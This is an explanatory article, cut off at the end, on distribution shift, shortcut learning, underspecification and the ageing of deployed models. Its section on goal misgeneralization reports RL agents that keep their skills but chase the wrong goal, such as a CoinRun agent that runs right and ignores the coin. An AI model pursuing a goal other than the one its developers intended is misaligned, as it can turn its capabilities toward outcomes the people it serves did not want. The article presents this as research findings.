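# Distribution shift and retraining: why learning systems degrade when their environment changes

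## What a trained model assumes about the world

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its developers gather cases with known answers, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs closely match those answers. The distribution of the data is how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution the training data came from and the one the model encounters in use. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, lists distribution shift among the most common problems in putting models into production. The usual remedy is retraining, or fitting the model again on newer data.

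### Training, testing and the i.i.d. assumption

Write X for the input, Y for the correct answer, and f(x, w) for the model's output on a particular input x when its weights are w. A loss function L scores each output; the simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Developers want the expected loss, or risk, to be small. In the notation of Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, the risk is

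R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) p(x, y) dx dy

where p(x, y) is the joint distribution of inputs and answers. With the 0-or-1 loss, R(w) is just the probability of a mistake. Nobody knows p(x, y) for a real problem, so training works on a substitute: it looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over a sample of n cases, (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w)).

A flexible model can nearly memorise its training cases, so a low average error on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore hold back part of the data and measure the error on that part after training. The held-out cases had no influence on the weights, so the average error on them is a fair estimate of R(w), and it becomes more precise with more cases. But it estimates the risk under the distribution that produced the held-out cases, so it predicts later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution.

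This is half of the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that every case, in training and in use, is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call it the fundamental assumption behind most machine learning. It often fails. Developers of radiology software typically split one collection of images into a training set and a held-out test set, so both sets come from the same scanners and patients. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models in Clinical Radiology Practice*, conclude that the held-out score does not reliably predict performance in the clinic. They distinguish this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly even on held-out images from its own hospital, whereas a model that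 is not overfitted can do well on those images and still fail at another hospital.

### Why a frozen model's error can change at all

A frozen model is one whose weights nobody updates after deployment. It computes the same function on its thousandth day as on its first, so it is slightly misleading when practitioners describe such models as "decaying".

The risk depends on the loss L, the function f and the distribution p. Freezing the model fixes f, and L stays the same as long as the model's users count mistakes in the same way, so the expected error of a frozen model can change only if the joint distribution changes. A frozen model divides all possible pairs of input and correct answer into a fixed set it gets right and a fixed set it gets wrong. The error rate is the share of incoming cases that fall in the second set, and it changes only if cases arrive in different proportions.

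The error rate can therefore rise by no more than the amount of probability that has moved, but a large amount can move without anyone noticing. For example, a new scanner that brightens every image very slightly has moved every case in this sense.

The argument concerns expected error. The error measured in a month with two hundred cases will vary by chance even if the distribution stays the same. The argument also defines X as the input the model actually receives, so recalibrating a sensor or switching a field from pounds to kilograms changes the distribution, even if nothing changes in the world outside. The converse does not hold, because a distribution can change a great deal without changing the expected error if cases move between regions where the model errs equally often.

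Ageing, the growth of a frozen model's error with time since training, therefore depends on both the model and its environment. If the environment never changes, the error should not grow.

### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is for a given input. P(Y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(X|Y) is how likely each input is for a given answer. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these stay fixed.

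In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not (covariates are the model's inputs). Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke, but not the risk that goes with any given habit. Storkey argues that this should make no difference to the prediction, because one person's risk does not depend on how much other people smoke. He is correct if the model has P(Y|X) exactly right. But most models are approximations, and they fit best where training cases were plentiful, because training minimises average error. If the new cases fall mostly where training cases were sparse, the error goes up even though the right answers have not changed. Moreno-Torres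 and colleagues construct a small example with two clusters of inputs centred at −1.5 and 1.5. When the upper cluster moves to 0.5, the dividing line that the model learned is no longer the best one.

In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a hypothetical pneumonia detector trained in August on a year of chest X-rays, of which 0.1% show the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but more patients have it. Label shift is common in medicine because prevalence changes with the seasons, public health measures and the make-up of the population, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

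In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, so P(Y|X) changes. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a filter that picks out property news for someone looking for a home. Articles about houses are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not, until the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday. The correct labels then swap, although the same articles keep arriving in the same proportions. Because the inputs haven't changed, the filter's operator can detect the drift only from feedback on the filter's answers.

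Label shift also changes P(Y|X), because by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y) / P(X). If a disease is more common in January than in August, the same faint shadow on an X-ray is more likely to indicate it in January. But P(X|Y), how the disease looks on an X-ray, stays the same. Under concept drift, as González and colleagues define it, both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change.

Whether a change counts as concept drift can also depend on which inputs the developers chose to record. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, trace drift to circumstances missing from the inputs. One of their examples is "mild weather", which means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. If a model classifies weather as mild using only the temperature, moving it between the two regions causes concept drift. If the region is also an input, the rule linking inputs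 to answers stays fixed and the same move is a covariate shift, which is still severe if the training data came only from Siberia.

The choice between covariate shift and label shift usually depends on the direction of causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the answer, and label shift for problems where the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Confusing the two can lead to errors. If the only input is whether a patient coughs, someone who assumes covariate shift will hold the probability of pneumonia given a cough constant, but Lipton and colleagues point out that it may rise steeply in an epidemic.

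In the setting of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. Telling them apart requires knowledge of how the cases arise. González and colleagues show that the two can even coincide. If the classes never overlap, a change in their frequencies satisfies both definitions. And if everything can change together, old data offer no guarantee about new cases. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) considered such combined shifts impossible to solve.

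### A screening test that gets worse without changing

Label shift can degrade a model's predictions even when its error rates within each class stay the same. For example, a medical test might have 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have a condition, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who do not. Under label shift, both rates hold in a new population. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any fixed classifier. The rates don't change because the output depends on the true label only through the input, and the distribution of inputs within each class is the same as before.

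If 1,000 people take the test in a clinic where 10% have the condition, it flags 90 of the 100 who have it and 90 of the 900 who do not, so half of the positive results are correct.

When the same test is used on 1,000 people from the general population, where 1% have the condition, it flags 9 of the 10 who have it and 99 of the 990 who do not. Only 9 of the 108 positives, or about 8%, are correct. A doctor who learned in the clinic to expect half of positives to be correct will now greatly overestimate the chance that a patient who tests positive has the condition.

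| | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positives | 90 | 9 |
| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| Share of positives that are right | 50% | about 8% |
| Share of all results that are right | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both places because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal here. The joint distribution changes without changing the error rate, but the test becomes far less useful to anyone who acts on a positive result. Someone who tracked only accuracy would miss this. The argument about frozen models holds for whichever measure of error a model's users choose, but they have to choose the one that matters to them.

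Someone who knows the two rates can also correct for the shift. The test flags 18% of people in the clinic and 10.8% outside it, and combining these figures with the two rates gives a prevalence of 10% in the clinic and 1% outside. The method of Lipton and colleagues does this for any number of classes without new labels, provided that the shift is a label shift.

### How shifts arrive

A shift across places is present from the first day a model is used in the new place. Storkey's examples include pattern-recognition software that a company developed for its own cameras and now wants to sell for use with others. The difference between the two settings doesn't depend on how much time has passed, and fresher data from the original setting will not help. A shift over time starts near zero and may grow. Storkey also describes network-intrusion software built on four-year-old data, which may once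 have suited its environment well. People often confuse the two shifts when a model performs poorly, but a shift across places calls for data from the new place, while a shift over time calls for recent data.

Gama and colleagues describe several patterns of change over time, using the examples of a sensor in a chemical plant and a reader of property news. Drift is sudden when the plant replaces the sensor with one that has a different calibration. It is incremental when the sensor slowly wears out and its readings change in many small steps. They call drift "gradual" when it goes back and forth, as when the reader returns to an old interest for a while before dropping it, though in ordinary usage the word covers incremental drift too. Drift can also be recurring, as in fashion, so data or models from an earlier period can become accurate again. Widmer and Kubat's algorithms stored old descriptions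 so they could reuse them in such cases. A single outlier is not drift, and a model should not adapt to it.

The cause of a shift also matters. The seasons and an ageing population change the data regardless of the model, so they have no particular tendency to hit its weak points, whereas an adversary targets them. A spammer, for example, looks for spam that a fixed filter lets through and then sends more of it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that such adversaries can produce any type of shift.

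Using a model can also change the data. When forecasts alter the outcomes they describe, this effect is called performative prediction. A related problem in lending is that lenders learn whether people repay only if they approved the loans, so applicants rejected by one model are missing from the next model's training data.

### Where the terms come from

Two groups of researchers developed this vocabulary, mostly separately. The earlier group worked on programs that learn continuously from a stream of examples. In *Beyond Incremental Processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) presented STAGGER, a program that could track what they called concept drift while tolerating noisy data. Their opening example is weather forecasting after a volcanic eruption, when the usual signs of rain become unreliable for months.

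The other group came from statistics. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, along with a correction that gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new ones. "Dataset shift" comes from the 2009 book, which grew out of a 2006 workshop. Its editors complained that textbook methods assume the training and test distributions are identical.

Researchers have never fully agreed on what to call these shifts. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift. Gama and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, and "real" concept drift for a change in P(Y|X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer "concept shift" for a change in the relationship between inputs and answers.

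## Why small changes can cause large errors

If a hospital buys a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter, its radiologists will probably read the images as well as before, but a frozen model may do worse because nothing in training forces it to use the features that a radiologist uses. The model may depend on a cue that the new scanner removes. It may be one of many models that would have given the same outputs on the old images but give different outputs on the new ones. Or thousands of changes to the image, each too small to notice, may add up to a large change in the model's output.

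### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. Training lowers the average loss, so any cue that helps with this can gain influence over the output, even if it is unrelated to the cause. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem, and that researchers in animal psychology, education and linguistics have run into similar problems.

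In a well-known case from dermatology, doctors had drawn surgical ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs came to rely heavily on the ink. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why this worked well on the training data. The ink recorded a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information that the photograph did not contain. But when a network is used to help make the diagnosis, nobody has marked the lesion yet, so the cue is missing.

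Testing on held-out photographs would not expose the problem, because those photographs have ink on them too. Held-out tests can even favour the shortcut. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives each case a shape, which is the real basis of the answer, and a colour. The colour agrees with the answer 98% of the time in the training data but only 2% of the time after the shift. A model trained in the ordinary way was about 99% accurate before the shift and 14% accurate after it, while a predictor that used only the shape stayed near 85% throughout. A developer who compared the two on held-out data from the training distribution would have chosen the model that failed after the shift.

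Few real cues reverse as completely as this. If the colour had become uninformative instead, a model that used only colour would still have fallen to 50%, far below its score in testing.

### Game agents that do worse when the game gets easier

The clearest experiments on shortcuts use video games, because researchers can change one element of a game and keep the rest the same. The players are programs, usually called agents, trained by reinforcement learning. They try actions and adjust their weights to earn more reward, here points.

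In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent in the Atari version moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Its paddle therefore stays close to the ball's height, and agents learn to track the paddle instead of the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) tested this by freezing the opponent's paddle each time it had returned the ball. Agents trained on the ordinary game with PPO, a common training algorithm, averaged 16.0 on that game and −12.6 on the altered one. A small group of human players did badly at both, scoring −13.7 and −12.2, but the change did not hurt them. Agents trained on the altered game from the start reached 18.1, so it was not too hard to learn.

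A developer could easily have missed the shortcut. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choices, marked the ball as well as both paddles. These maps show that an element matters, but not how the agent uses it.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the method to many more games. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers overwrote values in the emulated console's memory while a game was running. Most of their changes make the game easier, so if an agent does worse on one of these easier versions, added difficulty cannot be the reason. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, all the cars stop moving. In Frostbite, the floating ice blocks that the player jumps between stay still. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts disappear.

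To check that these versions were easier, the researchers recruited people online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and an altered version for 15 minutes each. (The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another.) Human scores rose on the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where police cars now chased the player constantly, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout.

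The agents that learned directly from screen pixels mostly got worse. IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more.

The researchers picked the 15 versions partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figure of 10 out of 15 can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary change does this much damage. On a broader set of about 30 altered versions of 17 games, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players. An agent that starts far above human level can lose half its score and still be very good. Agents called SCoBots, which first identify the objects on the screen and then choose actions with decision trees, held up better. They lost about 20% overall, and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes had little effect on agents of this kind, but many gameplay changes still affected them.

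An agent's score can also drop because it lacks a skill, rather than because it relied on a misleading cue as a shortcut. In the 2024 experiments, PPO agents scored about 1,800 points on ordinary Kangaroo and zero when the monkeys and coconuts were removed. Agents trained on this safer version also scored zero. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never received a reward for reaching the end of the level, so they had no reason to learn to go there.

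### Equally good models that disagree

Almost any network trained on the inked photographs would tend to rely on the ink. But D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same held-out error. The held-out error then gives no basis for choosing among them, and arbitrary details of training, such as the random starting weights, determine which one the developer gets.

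Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic. Let N be the size of the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease and I the number infected. The transmission rate is β, and people stay infectious for D days on average. The number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β (I/N) S − I/D

At the start almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S is close to N and the right-hand side is roughly (β − 1/D) I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early case counts determine only that difference.

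Suppose the early data show a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Both β = 0.25 with D = 20 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 fit this equally well. About 48% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 1.5% with the second. A program that fits the curve by gradually adjusting β and D will end up at one pair or another depending on where it started. More early case counts would hardly help. Epidemiologists choose between such pairs using outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

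D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on corrupted ones.

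The copies also gave different answers more often for individual pictures in ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Two copies typically differed on 51% of these images, compared with about 25% of ordinary ImageNet images of the same kinds of object.

The team found the same pattern in ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Again, the versions differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. They performed similarly on the types of camera in the training data, but varied more on a type that was not in it.

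The random seed can determine how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. Researchers made 100 versions of a language model that judges how similar two sentences are, and measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

But underspecification, at least as these experiments measure it, explains only part of the drop in performance. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 copies' scores by 56 points on average, while the copies differed from one another by only a few points. Most of the loss must come from what they had in common, such as their training data and design, so picking the best-performing seed would recover little of it. Changing the seed samples only a small part of the range of models that would fit the data, as D'Amour and colleagues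 acknowledge, so the true range of behaviour is probably wider.

### Many small changes in the same direction

Even a model with no shortcut in the usual sense can be sensitive to changes that nobody would notice, simply because it has a lot of inputs. Consider a model that multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Suppose that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and that the model answers "yes" when the score s is above zero. If every input shifts by 0.01, some up and some down, each shift changes the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

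If 1,000 small input changes each shift the score by 0.001 in the same direction, the total shift is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical total is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. A case that starts with a score of 0.5 would keep its answer under the random changes but could get a different one under the coordinated changes, even though no input moves by more than 0.01 in either scenario.

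The difference grows with the number of inputs, because the coordinated change is proportional to that number and the random change only to its square root. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses this argument to explain adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered very slightly to cause a mistake. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 inputs in which a linear classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest change that could cause an error.

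A systematic change in the inputs, such as one caused by a new camera, can affect a model's score much more than random noise of the same size, but only to the extent that it lines up with the model's weights. Unlike an adversary's changes, the camera's aren't designed to match the weights. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and the camera raises every input by 0.01. The score then changes by 0.01 times the sum of the weights. That is zero if half the weights are positive, but if 600 are positive, the score rises by 0.2, about six times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. It also rises by 0.2 for every case, whereas noise raises some scores and lowers others.

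A small change to an input can cause an error even if it only partly aligns with the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), if an adversary can use only a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions in which an input can vary, the change needed to fool a linear classifier is about ten times as large as it would be if the adversary could use all of them. In an image, that change may still be too small to see.

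This argument applies only partly to deep networks, because they are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found experimentally that the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear regions, more than a path in a random direction did. The network therefore did not behave like a single linear model between the two images, so the argument does not apply directly. Having many inputs is enough to make a linear model fragile, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are fragile.

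### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do in a new setting. The result covers yes-or-no classification. Call the setting that supplied the training data the source and the setting of use the target. For every model h in the class of models that training could have chosen,

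target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is the one that a developer can estimate from held-out data. The divergence d measures how different the inputs are in the two settings, counting only differences that this class of models can detect. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves.

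The proof takes only a few steps. Let h* be the model with that lowest combined error.

1. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree in the source.
3. In the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree there no more often than the sum of their source errors.

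Adding these up gives the source error of h, ½d, and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

The λ term covers changes in the correct labels. If concept drift has reversed them, no single model does well in both settings, and λ is large even if the inputs look exactly the same. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that reducing the divergence to zero may not be enough. Developers can estimate d without new labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but they cannot estimate λ that way because it depends on the correct labels in the target.

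The bound is a worst case, often far above the actual error. If the source error is 5%, half of d is 30 percentage points and λ is 4%, the bound on the target error is 39%, but the actual target error could still be 5%. The proof depends only on the disagreement between h and h*, whereas d is determined by the pair of models whose disagreement changes most between the two settings, and that pair may be unrelated to the model in use.

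With a flexible class of models, the bound can become useless. For the hospital's brighter scanner, suppose the class contains two models that agree on every old image and disagree on every brighter one. Half of d is then 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100% on the brighter images, even though the actual error may not have risen. The bound is also the same for all models with the same source error, so a developer cannot use it to choose among the 50 ResNet-50 copies.

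### How far large models have closed the gap

Results from image recognition experiments have been more regular than the theory would suggest. Two of the best-known tests date from 2019. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, simulated snow and other corruptions to ImageNet's test images at five levels of intensity. ImageNetV2 is a new set of images for the same categories, which researchers use to check whether models fit the original test images too closely.

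*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on shifts of this kind. Accuracy after the shift usually rose in step with accuracy before it, regardless of the model's design, the amount of training data or the length of training. The relationship was tighter than existing theory predicted, though it was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for one set of tissue images. Among the 50 ResNet-50 copies, scores on ordinary images were a poor guide to scores on corrupted ones, but the copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, so they differed too little for this trend to show.

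Since then, models trained on far more images have closed much of the gap. The ResNet-50 copies averaged 26% on ObjectNet. A larger network in the same 2020 experiments, first trained on 300 million images, reached 52%. The best result in *DINOv3* (2025), a comparison of recent image models, is 80%. The test procedures differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but these differences are far too small to explain the improvement.

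| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 79.5% | 69.0% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% |

In these figures from *DINOv3*, every model still loses 7 to 10 points on ImageNetV2. The models' scores differ much more on ObjectNet. AIMv2 and DINOv3 are half a point apart on ImageNet but ten points apart on ObjectNet, so for strong models, ImageNet accuracy has become a poor guide to how well they handle a shift.

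It is harder to tell whether the newer models generalise better or have just seen similar images in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web image collections already contain plenty of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. For a model trained on them, the distortions in ImageNet-C are hardly a shift. The team therefore invented six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with image patches.

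One large model scored 99.8% when sorting the undistorted images into 16 categories, but only 45% on the mosaics and 25% on the stickers. After further training on images with the same distortions, it scored 81% on the mosaics and 67% on the stickers, so the distorted images still contained enough information for it to do better.

People found the distorted images hard too. In laboratory tests with 19 participants, the best models matched or beat the best human observers on most of the distortions. People still did better on the strongest version of one distortion, which breaks the image into bent vertical lines. A few years earlier, humans had been far ahead on tests of this type. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models really have become better at handling unexpected images. But models and people tended to make mistakes on different images, so a person may not be able to guess from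 an image whether a model will get it right.

This mismatch also appears in models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with up to 30 billion parameters on 133 kinds and degrees of distortion. On one of its two question sets, most mild distortions lowered a model's score by no more than a point. Making the images much darker lowered scores by 1.6 points on average. But a mild blur like the view through textured glass lowered them by 8.1 points, and the worst distortions, which resampled or warped the image, lowered them by up to 34. Turning an image upside down did more harm than almost any severe distortion. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

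Sensitivity to resampling is a particular problem because software often resizes images before a model receives them. An engineer who changes the resizing step could greatly reduce accuracy without changing anything that users would notice.

Language models also use shortcuts. According to *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), they rely partly on links between a text's grammatical form and its subject, so their performance can drop when a familiar sentence pattern appears in text about a different subject. The experiments did not cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so they don't show how far the most capable current systems share this weakness.

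### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

The Pong agents played badly once their cue stopped working. An agent can also keep its skills after a change but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

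One example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. Researchers trained an agent with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

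During training, "go right" and "get the coin" had led to the same reward in every level, so the reward did not favor either one. Going right appears to be easier to learn. This resembles underspecification, where behaviors that do equally well in training can differ greatly afterwards.

In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was not obviously a mistake, since either colour or shape could have identified the goal during training.

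The goal a system learns can differ slightly from the goal it was rewarded for. In one game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worth nothing.

Describing an agent as having a goal is an interpretation of its behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and the researchers ran further tests before deciding that "move right" described its behaviour better. Their formal definition, which does not require the agent to want anything, applies when the agent earns little of the intended reward but still behaves more as if it were pursuing some reward than like a program with no goal.

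Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause.

More varied training helps, sometimes even when the added variety is small. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner until they varied the cheese's position over a fairly large area. So it is hard to know in advance how much variety a task needs.

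*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers an explanation of why rare exceptions may not be enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so training does little to correct the agent. The paper proposes training for the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward achievable in a level. Levels in which the agent pursues the wrong goal then count heavily, however rare they are. The paper proves that an agent close to this optimum will not pursue the wrong goal, at least in the class of situations the paper analyses.

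## How fast deployed models lose accuracy

How fast a frozen model loses accuracy depends partly on its environment, so researchers have to measure it for each task. Their results range from no detectable loss to nearly eight points a year.

### Measuring ageing

A study of how fast a model loses accuracy needs to score it on many later dates, because a single later score cannot show whether the loss was gradual, sudden or temporary. A model that is 90% accurate when new and 84% accurate a year later may have lost half a point every month, lost all six points in one week, or be in a seasonal dip that will soon reverse.

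Even when a model is tested on many dates, the later cases may have been harder. The best check is to train a second model on current data and test both on the same cases. If the new model also scores 84%, the old model's age probably had little to do with the drop.

*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) reports this comparison for eight language tasks, using the early language model GPT-2. In one task, the model predicts a US politician's party from a single tweet. The scores are F1 scores, which run up to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on other tweets from 2015 but only 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a drop of 43 points. Even a model trained on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on that year's tweets, so about 13 points of the drop came from the 2020 tweets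 being harder and about 30 from the age of the training data.

To summarise a task in one number, Luu and colleagues hold the test period t fixed and vary the training period t′. If S(t′→t) is the score of a model trained on t′ and tested on t, they compute

D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

When a mismatch lowers the score, D is negative for training data older than the test data and positive for newer training data. The best-fitting line for D against t′ therefore slopes upwards, and its slope is the number of points lost per year of mismatch. The temporal degradation score is the average of these slopes over the test periods.

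Scores for predicting a politician's party fell fastest, by 7.72 points a year. Some of that loss came from label shift, because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020. Scores for identifying which of three news organisations published an article fell by 5.46 points a year. Scores for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review fell by only 0.26 points a year and had no clear relationship with time.

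The degradation score averages over training data that is too old and training data that is too new, but a deployed model is used only on newer data. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained small language models on web text from one year at a time, then compared each with a model trained on the test year. The loss grew with the gap between the years and was larger when the test text was newer than the training text. If the same is true of the tasks that Luu and colleagues studied, their scores understate how fast a deployed model degrades.

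### A clinical model over eight years

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, measured ageing in models that use hospital records to predict whether a mental health patient will attempt suicide within a year. They report AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who made an attempt than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. They define the ageing effect after Δ years as

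A(Δ) = 1/(T − Δ) × Σ (AUCₜ − AUCₜ₋Δ) / (AUCₜ − 0.5)

where the sum runs over the test years t from Δ + 1 to T. Both models in each term face patients from year t, but one learned from data up to that year and the other from data that ended Δ years earlier. If the new model reaches 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the old one has lost 0.03 of the 0.30 by which the new model beats guessing, so the ageing effect is 10%.

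At Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, a model trained on all available years lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. A model trained only on the most recent year lost more than 17% after eight years. The period included a change in the diagnostic coding system and the COVID-19 pandemic.

The paper proposes a training method, ADAPT, which prepares a model for the worst of a range of plausible mixtures of past and present patterns. ADAPT's performance fell by 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight. The performance of an older method, Maximin, fell even less over eight years, by 5.2%, but mainly because it started lower, with an average AUC on current patients of 0.73, against 0.815 for ADAPT. A hospital that compared models only by how much they decline could therefore choose the least accurate one.

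### Flights, stocks, weather and waiting rooms

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested whether models lost accuracy over time on 32 datasets. Fifteen datasets covered flight delays at US airports, 11 covered daily closing stock prices, four covered waiting times at outpatient clinics and two covered the weather in Basel. They fitted four standard types of model (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks) to each dataset, giving 128 pairs of model and dataset. They kept only pairs in which the model predicted well at first, and avoided datasets in which the predicted quantity changed abruptly.

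They then ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. The outcome was the relative error

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

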